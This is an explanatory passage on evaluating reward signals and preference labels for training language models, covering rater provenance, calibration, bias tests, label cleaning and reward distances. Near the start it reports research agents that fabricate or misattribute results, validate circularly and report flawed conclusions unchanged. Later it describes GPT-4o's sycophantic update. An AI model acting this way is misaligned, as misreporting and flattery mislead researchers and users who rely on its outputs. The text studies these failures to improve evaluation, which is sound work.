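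The models in that study are old by current standards, but newer ones have similar problems. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and agent software, using an AI judge they had checked against human experts. The judge found circular validation or similar shortcuts, such as using a test that the result couldn't fail, in 69.0% of runs, and claims that nothing in the run supported in 60.5%. Invented results were less common and depended much more on the model, ranging from 3% to 36% of runs.

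One agent had to search for a design that would reduce errors in a quantum computer. The program it delivered returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if someone changed a setting. The agent explained this in the code's documentation, but that helps only if somebody reads it. In 82.5% of all runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

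A false result can contain a real number. In *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, agents wrote papers about their own experiments. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from these papers against the agents' files. They found 53 results without proper support, and 47 of these were real values from the wrong place. One paper gave a method's fidelity as 0.9992, which was the score of the baseline the method was meant to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims.

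None of these studies examined reward functions or measured how often a placeholder reward ends up in finished work. Applying them to reward signals is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a training script is software and its reward is one of the components most likely to be missing during development. An agent asked to build an RLHF program on a computer with no raters and no reward model has to substitute something for them before the code will run.

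Suppose it writes a function called "preference_score" that favours longer answers, and adds a comment that real labels should replace it. Training works and the average score rises by 30%. Someone then reports this as a 30% improvement in human preference. Anyone who checks the logs will find the 30% figure, just as the 1.57 was in the agent's files, but the figure measures length.

In this case, no one was asked for their preferences. Unlike a simulator trained on human feedback, which carries some information about what people wanted, the length rule contains only a programmer's or an agent's guess at what would make the code run. Collecting more of its labels would therefore never bring the policy closer to anyone's wishes.

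### Raters who consult a model

Labels can come from real people and still contain a model's opinions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Most of the 44 removed them or marked them, but six kept them without any special treatment. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing website, said they used language models for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI for parts of the survey itself.)

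Those figures are for written answers, and raters may use models less when they only have to click on the better response. Those who do are also harder to catch, because the researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and there is no writing style to check when a rater only chooses between two answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose looking for information that a model couldn't have supplied. Whoever commissioned the labels first has a language model answer the same questions. The method then groups together questions to which the model gave the same answer and compares each worker with another worker. Here is a small example:

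| Who answered | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | A | A |
| Another worker | A | B |
| A worker who copies the model | A | A |
| A worker who judges carefully | A | B |

A worker gains a point for matching the other worker on the same question and loses one for matching the other worker's answer to a different question. The copier gains a point for matching on question 1 but loses one because the copier's answer to question 2 also matches the other worker's answer to question 1, for a total of zero. The careful worker matches on both questions and has no matches between different questions, for a total of 2.

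The method requires that people agree with one another in ways the model's answers don't explain, and Zhang and colleagues found such agreement in two datasets of subjective labels. This held when the cheats and the person checking them used the same model. The team tested the method on simulated cheats, and warns that workers who mix their own judgement with a model's in more complicated ways may be much harder to detect. An honest worker who happened to agree with the model every time would also score zero. The score is therefore safer as a reason to examine someone's work than as a reason to withhold their pay.

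Developers may also deliberately show raters a model's answer to save time or improve quality. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators to test how this affects the labels. Five people read each of 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes it contained. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

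| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes that the majority marked "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

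The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's answers were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved towards its answers. The suggestions had a strong effect even when annotators knew they came from an AI. They made people more confident but not faster, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

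The experiment doesn't prove that the unaided labels were better. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people overlooked, or it may have understood "Basing decisions on data" more broadly than they did. Finding themes is also a different task from choosing between two answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in preference data. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat a person's approval of a model's label as an independent check on the model.

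The effect on a reward model could be large. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but half of all raters accept whatever a model suggests. A's share rises to 80% if the model suggests A and falls to 30% if it suggests B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score should exceed B's by 0.4. The reward model would instead learn a gap of 1.4 in the first case, which exaggerates the majority's preference, and −0.8 in the second, which reverses it.

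These labels would also look unusually reliable, because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, and raters who see the same suggestion will agree more. The disagreement is lost before anyone can study the data, so if the 40% who preferred B belong mostly to one group of users, the developer may never find out that this group wanted something different.

Model assistance can still be useful. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the most valuable human labels came from raters who had search engines and AI assistants. Looking up a fact before deciding is different from approving a model's verdict, but both may appear in the finished dataset as human labels.

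### What a thumbs-up measures

Even labels that come entirely from humans sometimes don't measure what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

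OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

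This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's contribution is unknown.

A thumbs-up means that someone liked an answer when they read it. A developer usually wants to know whether the answer was good for that person, and whether another answer would have been better. For example, a user who plans to leave a secure job and asks what the model thinks may well give a thumbs-up to enthusiastic praise. If the plan fails six months later, the rating doesn't change. The user also saw only one answer, so the rating can't show whether they would have preferred a more careful one.

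The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tries new models on a small number of users, and the measures it lists for these trials include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups was then tested partly on whether it earned them, which is circular evaluation with real people in place of a simulator.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it went ahead because users in the trial seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts were also human judgements, from far fewer people, but the testers were considering how the model ought to behave, which was closer to what OpenAI needed to know.

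Other kinds of user feedback are closer to ordinary preference data. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions better than any hired rater, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and estimating how attentive each user is:

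$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often careful raters choose the stronger model, and $\eta$ measures how attentive a user is, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If careful raters choose the stronger model 70% of the time and a user chooses it 60% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.5. The developer can then train only on labels from users with a high $\eta$.

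This is a good way to remove random clicks, but it wouldn't have solved the GPT-4o problem. An attentive user who always picks the more flattering answer will get a high $\eta$ if the stronger model is also the more flattering one. Someone who thoughtfully prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look careless, and the developer will discard their labels.

The harm in such cases is a bias toward agreeable answers. Checking only whether people produced the labels will not reveal it, and collecting more clicks will strengthen it in the reward model.

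### What a provenance record should state

Labeling data only as "human" or "synthetic" would leave most of these problems undetected. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to existing tools for better record-keeping, including W3C PROV, a standard for describing how data was produced, and established practices for documenting datasets. For preference data, the record should start with who or what made each choice. If a model or program made the choice, the record should also include the source of the information it used.

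For human raters, the record should include the exact question, the instructions and everything shown on the screen, including any suggestion from a model. It should keep each person's label under an anonymous identifier as well as the majority label, and it should include ties and refusals to choose. It should also list any later changes, such as flipped or discarded labels.

Finally, the record should state what the labels are for, because a label that works well for testing code may be worthless for training a product. It should also name whatever evaluated the trained policy, so that readers can spot circular evaluation.

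Here is a complete entry for the comparisons behind the tenfold gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | Choices between two answers to the same prompt, one choice per prompt |
| Who or what chose | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. No person saw these answers |
| Source of the labeller's information | Real human feedback. The number of raters, their backgrounds and their instructions are not stated |
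| Question asked | None. The simulator scored both answers, and a program drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Suggestions shown to the labeller | None |
| Prompts | Up to 200,000, from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, maths, science and other topics |
| Source of the answers | The 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, at its current stage of training |
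| Choice of pairs | From 16 answers, the pair on which 100 small networks' predictions varied most |
| Ties and repeat judgements | No ties, and one draw per pair |
| Changes after labelling | None stated |
| Purpose | Research on how many labels different training algorithms need |
| Judge of the trained policy | The same simulator, on 1,000 new prompts |
| Check against people | None stated |
| Suitable claim | The method matched offline RLHF with a tenth as many simulated labels |
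| Unsuitable claim | The method needs a tenth as many human labels |

A good record distinguishes "none" from "not stated" in this entry. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to trace numbers to their sources, most of the results it couldn't verify turned out to be properly supported. A missing detail likewise doesn't show that the developers did anything wrong, but it is a reason to ask them about it. The most important detail to ask about here is who gave the original human feedback, because the simulator learned its preferences from those people.

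## Checking a reward signal without training a policy

A developer needs to know whether a reward scores good behaviour above bad, which a record of where the labels came from doesn't show. Training a policy would test this, but it is expensive, and a bad result may be due to the training instead of the reward. Cheaper tests, from running the reward function on a few invented answers to paying people to repeat their judgements, can find many faults first.

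### Testing a written function

The quickest test, which takes minutes, is to write down a few behaviours whose correct order is obvious and check that the reward function puts them in that order. Suppose a walking robot's reward gives 1 point at every moment for staying up, adds the robot's speed and subtracts a tenth of its effort. The developer can calculate by hand that a robot standing still without effort scores 1, while a robot walking at a speed of 1 with an effort of 12 scores 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. A policy trained on this reward would learn to stand still.

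Here are some cases for a function that compares a boxed maths answer with a stored answer of 1/2:

| Test answer | Correct reward | What a wrong reward would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 in a box | 1 | The function can't find or read the box |
| 2/3 in a box | 0 | It rewards the box, whatever is inside |
| 0.5 in a box | 1 | It compares characters, not values |
| Twenty fractions in twenty boxes, including 1/2 | 0 | It accepts a match anywhere, so guessing pays |
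| An empty answer | 0 | It mishandles missing text |

Extreme inputs, such as an empty answer or one of 100,000 tokens, are worth testing because a policy may well produce them during training. A reward function that divides by the answer's length will fail on an empty one. If it returns an invalid number instead of stopping, GRPO can't calculate the group's average reward, and that one answer makes the update invalid for the whole group.

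Invented cases cover only the faults that the developer thought of. To find others, a program can score several thousand answers from the untrained policy, and the developer can read the twenty with the highest scores. The program can then change those answers at random, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. If the signal rewards answers close to 20 tokens long, this search would soon find gibberish of the right length. The same method works on a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues used such a search to find strange text with high scores. A search that finds no faults is only weak evidence that the signal is sound, because a policy in training tries far more answers.

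### Accuracy on human comparisons

For a reward model, the usual check is ranking accuracy, here the share of held-out comparisons in which the answer that people preferred gets the higher score. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary and a public reward model on the same human votes, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
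| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With 195 pairs, chance could move a result by about 7 points either way, so the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing. Leaving out ties removes pairs that people found hard to choose between, which probably raises both models' scores.

No reward model could score 100%, because people disagree. A model scores highest by always picking the more popular answer. In the earlier example of a crowd split 70 to 30 on every question, this strategy matched one person's label 70% of the time, although two people agreed only 58% of the time. It would match the majority vote of three people 78% of the time. A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which two people agree.

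*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats agreement between experts as a practical upper bound on its model's accuracy. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper concludes that its model, at 65.68% accuracy, has closed most of the gap. But 71.4% is the lowest the upper bound could be. It would be correct if experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If every pair were equally contested, a perfect model would match a single expert about 83% of the time. The paper's model may therefore have anywhere from 6 to 17 points left to gain, and possibly more if the test labels are majority votes.

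*UrbanAlign* (2026) estimates the ceiling more directly. For each pair of street photographs, a program splits the raters at random into two groups and checks whether the groups' majorities agree. They did so on 81.6% of pairs when the question was which street looked safer, and on 86.7% when it was which looked more depressing. The paper's model scored 81.8% and 68.5%, so it did about as well as people on safety but had a lot left to learn about what people find depressing. (Each group has only half the raters, so the true ceilings are probably a little higher.)

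Some existing models are much further from the ceiling. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. It estimated the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, and none of nine off-the-shelf models agreed with the majority more than 55% of the time.

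A reward model may score well on a test by relying on the wrong features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. Among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the preferred answer perfectly. A reward model could get those questions right by rewarding apologies, without judging whether the request was dangerous. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that simple features also help predict the human labels in HH-RLHF. Ten language models that read only the text scored below 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Adding four measurements, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84.

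Accuracy is also a poor test of the training data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting a quarter of the training labels lowered accuracy on the older RewardBench only from 84.3% to 80.4%, so a developer who saw the lower figure would have no reason to suspect the labels. The benchmark's own labels seem sound. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students judged 50 of the items that ten leading models most often got wrong, and their majority verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time. These results don't show whether higher accuracy leads to a better policy.

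### Accuracy on simulated labels

If a simulator supplied the test labels, accuracy measures agreement with the simulator only. Imagine 100 pairs on which the simulator and people agree 70 times, and two reward models, X and Y:

| Reward model | Matches the simulator | Matches people, at worst | Matches people, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 65 | 75 |
| Y | 80 | 50 | 90 |

X departs from the simulator on 5 pairs. If people agree with the simulator on all 5, X matches people on only 65 pairs. If all 5 are among the 30 pairs on which people and the simulator disagree, X matches people on 75. Y departs from the simulator on 20 pairs, so it could match people on anywhere from 50 to 90. Y looks much worse than X on simulated labels but may be much better at predicting people, and testing it on more simulated labels would not show this.

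A reward model can score much higher on simulated labels than on human ones. In one of the robot-hand datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, human labels contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time. A reward model that learned the task's reward perfectly would therefore score 100% on the simulated labels and 40% on the human ones.

### Calibration

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that puts one answer ahead by 1 point predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and a calibration test checks whether they do. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a standard measure, the expected calibration error. A program sorts the pairs into groups with similar predictions and calculates

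$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m P(B_m)\,\left|\,\text{predicted}(B_m) - \text{observed}(B_m)\right|$$

where $P(B_m)$ is the share of pairs in group $m$, and the other two terms are the average prediction and the actual rate in that group.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 73% chance that people will choose a particular answer in each of 100 pairs, and an 88% chance in each of another 100. People choose that answer in only 60 of the first 100 pairs and 70 of the second. The errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 15.5 points. The model is overconfident, though it may still rank the answers as well as possible. Multiplying all its scores by 0.4 would change the predictions to 60% and 69% without changing which answer ranks higher in any pair.

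*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects overconfidence with histogram binning, which in this example would replace 73% with 60% and 88% with 70%. The researchers worked out the corrections on half of each dataset, and the corrected predictions for the other half were closer to the observed choices than the original predictions were.

Overconfidence matters if the developer adds several rewards together or subtracts a KL penalty, because inflated scores from one model can outweigh the other terms. It doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

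A model can be calibrated without being useful. If the answers in each pair were in random order, a model that predicted 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated. The meaning of a prediction also depends on the test. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration on questions from RewardBench 2 that have one correct answer out of four. On these questions, a prediction of 73% should mean that the answer is correct 73% of the time, not that 73% of people prefer it.

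### Edits that change one feature

A tester can find out what a reward model responds to by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the scores. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, so the team could compare the scores with human judgments.

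The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Flattery was a problem mainly for language models acting as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

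Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest model favoured padding, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove a bias towards length, penalised it so much that they preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. When a correct answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

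The team also added the user's suggested answer to each question. They kept only questions the reward model could answer correctly without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

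A tester who tried only correct suggestions would have rated AllenAI's model the best of the five. Its results on wrong suggestions show that it often just defers to the user. Any feature that usually accompanies good answers therefore needs testing on bad answers too.

Fein's team reduced the biases for length, hedging and position by removing one direction from a model's internal activity, with little effect on its accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also made models reject correct suggestions.

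Edits that shouldn't affect the ranking can also test a reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes 28 such edits from an earlier benchmark, including turning the text into speech and back. The benchmark, *reWordBench* (2025), reports that small edits sometimes pushed leading reward models well below 50% accuracy. A model that ranked answers at random would score about 50%, so some of the edits must have raised the worse answers' scores relative to the better ones.

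All these tests depend on the edit changing only what the tester intended. Removing a feature seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge gave simple rewrites an average of 9.38 out of 10 for adding a feature but 7.97 for removing one. Testers must also choose what to edit, and Lamparth and colleagues list some less obvious candidates, such as redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Results for one reward model do not reliably predict results for another. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits answers to correct for such biases, found that the most useful edits varied with both the reward model and the dataset.

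### Repeating and comparing labels

The labels also need checking, which can be done directly by asking the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each choice is an independent draw and all pairs are equally difficult, about 80% of labels match the answer the person would choose more often, since two labels would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

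When participants had only slightly preferred an answer the first time, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases (59%). In the other 46 cases, they repeated it 34 times (74%). The researchers therefore tested models only on strong preferences. This is sensible, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance, and pairs with a strong preference are probably also easier for the models.

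Repeating every comparison would double the cost of a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a way to check consistency without new labels, by finding nearly identical prompts and answers that the same person rated at least 15 points apart. They found these inconsistencies throughout the typical rater's work, so removing a few careless people wouldn't have solved the problem.

Agreement between different raters needs a correction for luck. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

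$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is how often two raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each gave the same overall mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. If they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.43.

*PairPref* (2026) had two annotators check whether 200 pairs met a requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Given how often each annotator accepted a pair, the agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, so kappa is 0. The annotators may have been excellent, but because they accepted almost every pair, we can't tell from their answers whether they would have noticed a bad one.

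High values of kappa can also mislead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, but only after excluding underperforming annotators and samples with high disagreement. People judging the original samples would therefore agree less.

Labels with low agreement can still contain useful information. Before training anything, Zhu and colleagues compared their designers' rankings with those that random raters would produce, similar to how other researchers use random rewards as a control in training. On all nine criteria, the designers agreed with each other more than random raters would. Typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much signal as colour harmony.

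### Cleaning preference data

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44% of labels are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. If those errors were random, SHP's labels would be little better than chance. But calling a label wrong requires a standard for which answer was better, and a label that reflects an unusual preference may be mistaken for an error.

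Developers can try to find and remove bad labels automatically. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of doing so on four datasets, which include labels from both people and models. Cleaning doesn't require a policy, but to compare the methods, Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each version of the data, then scored its answers with a reward model that hadn't been used for cleaning.

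The best method used a committee of six public reward models. If more than half of them preferred the answer the label had rejected, the program removed the pair. In another version, it reversed the label instead.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
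| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs gave the highest score of any method on all four datasets, while reversing labels did worse than no cleaning on three of them. To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to these prompts tended to be generic or invented, so reversing the label couldn't help. In other pairs, the original label was correct.

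These scores probably overstate the benefit. Reward models chose which labels to keep and another reward model graded the result, so any biases they share would raise the score. GPT-4o also compared policies trained on the cleaned and original data, and policies trained on the committee's cleaned data won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties makes an improvement look larger, because if 30% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the figure would be 65% with no improvement. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on only 50 examples.

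The benefit also depended on the training algorithm. With CPO, an alternative to DPO, the same cleaning lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. Because nobody knows which labels were wrong, the benchmark can't measure how many good ones the committee discarded. The committee is especially likely to discard honest preferences that most people don't share.

### Distances between reward functions

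In a simulated task where the correct reward is known, a program can compare it directly with a learned one, but the comparison is difficult because two very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state a value $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started.

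Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores both kinds of change. It starts by removing any shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma\bar{R}$$

Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward for moves that start in state $s$, and $\bar{R}$ is the average for moves from all states. Both averages use states and actions drawn independently at random. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves, which removes differences in scale, and converts it into a distance:

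$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In this example, a robot is either at a goal or away from it, and the discount factor is 0.5. The "presence" reward gives 1 whenever a move ends at the goal. The "shaped" reward adds shaping to the presence reward, with a potential $\Phi$ of 2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The "entry" reward gives a reward only when the robot arrives from outside the goal, so the best policy is to keep leaving and coming back.

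| Move | Presence | Shaped | Entry | Presence and shaped, standardised | Entry, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Away to goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Goal to away | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward averages 1 over moves that start away from the goal, −1 over moves that start at the goal, and 0 over all four moves. The standardised value for leaving the goal is therefore −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0.5 × 0 = −0.5.

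Before standardisation, the shaped reward misleadingly correlates more strongly with the entry reward (0.82) than with the presence reward (0.71). After standardisation, the shaped and presence rewards are identical, so the distance between them is 0, and each is 0.53 from the entry reward.

Gleave's team tested EPIC on rewards they had trained on labels from a program, for a task where an agent must get around a wall. A reward model trained on comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them did badly.

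The result can depend on which moves the tester includes. The team built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. The measured distance between the two rewards was 0.017 with moves from a random policy and almost zero with moves from an expert, because neither policy went near the spot. With moves from a mixture of the two policies, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage failed at the real task.

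EPIC comes with a guarantee. If a policy is the best possible for one reward, the return it loses under the other is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ grows when the policies make moves that are rare in the tester's set. The guarantee holds even if the environment later changes, as long as the tester's moves still cover what the policies do. It is loose, however. At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600 times the typical reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest one.

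EPIC's random draws also include moves that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Learned rewards aren't trained on such moves, so their values for them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next state from a model of the environment. In the paper's simulated tasks, DARD was significantly better than earlier measures at predicting how well policies trained with learned rewards would perform. But the paper doesn't prove a limit on how much return a policy could lose, and part of the DARD calculation can still involve impossible moves.

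STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also removed a difference that EPIC and DARD leave in. If an action has an even chance of winning or losing, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing is worth the same in advance as 5 either way. One version of STARC standardises each reward as

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

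where $S'$ is a next state that the environment could actually produce, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as random movement. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are.

A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that raising one reward can't lower the other by much, relative to the range of returns available. A large distance guarantees that raising one could lower the other substantially. EPIC gives only the first of these guarantees, since two rewards that rank all policies the same way can still have a positive EPIC distance. STARC's guarantees apply only to the environment used to calculate the distance, and the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

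Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the return actually lost was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. On a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the researchers compared the true reward with four others whose correct order they knew. STARC ranked all four correctly, but it put a shaped copy of the true reward at a distance of 0.90 instead of 0, and the opposite reward at 1.71. In a task like this, only the order of the distances is informative.

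EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure the distance between two rewards, but human preference data contains only choices. For a chatbot, nobody has the correct reward to use as a reference. Gleave's team suggests that the makers of a benchmark could train a reference model on a large human dataset, but the distance would then measure agreement with that model, including its mistakes. They also suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group that agrees. This might reveal a model that differs from the rest, but if all the models learned from people who liked long answers, they could agree closely and share that bias.

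## Checking a reward signal by what it trains

A reward signal is meant to train a policy, so the most direct test is to train one and judge the result. Researchers often avoid this because training takes a lot of resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly a learned reward and the true one rank a set of recorded behaviours. The paper argues that a large and varied set shows more about the learned reward than the few behaviours a trained policy settles on. That is reasonable if the aim is to recover the true reward. But a policy in training gives up most behaviours early and repeats the ones that score highest, so a few scores can determine what it learns.

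### Why a good ranking can train a poor policy

Test pairs cover very little of what a policy could write. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible answers of 20 tokens. Once training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the test pairs, accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to the scores the policy will receive.

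A reward model's accuracy also falls when it wrongly scores answers that the policy hardly ever writes at the start of training, but these errors do almost no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy and two rewards that differ only on such answers. They prove that the policies trained on the two rewards stay close together for a given length of training.

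Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, too. With a KL penalty of strength $c$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/c}$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the policy starts out equally likely to write a good answer and a bad one. Two reward models both rank the good answer higher, one by 0.5 and the other by 0.02. Training on the first raises the good answer's probability to 99%, while training on the second raises it only to 55%.

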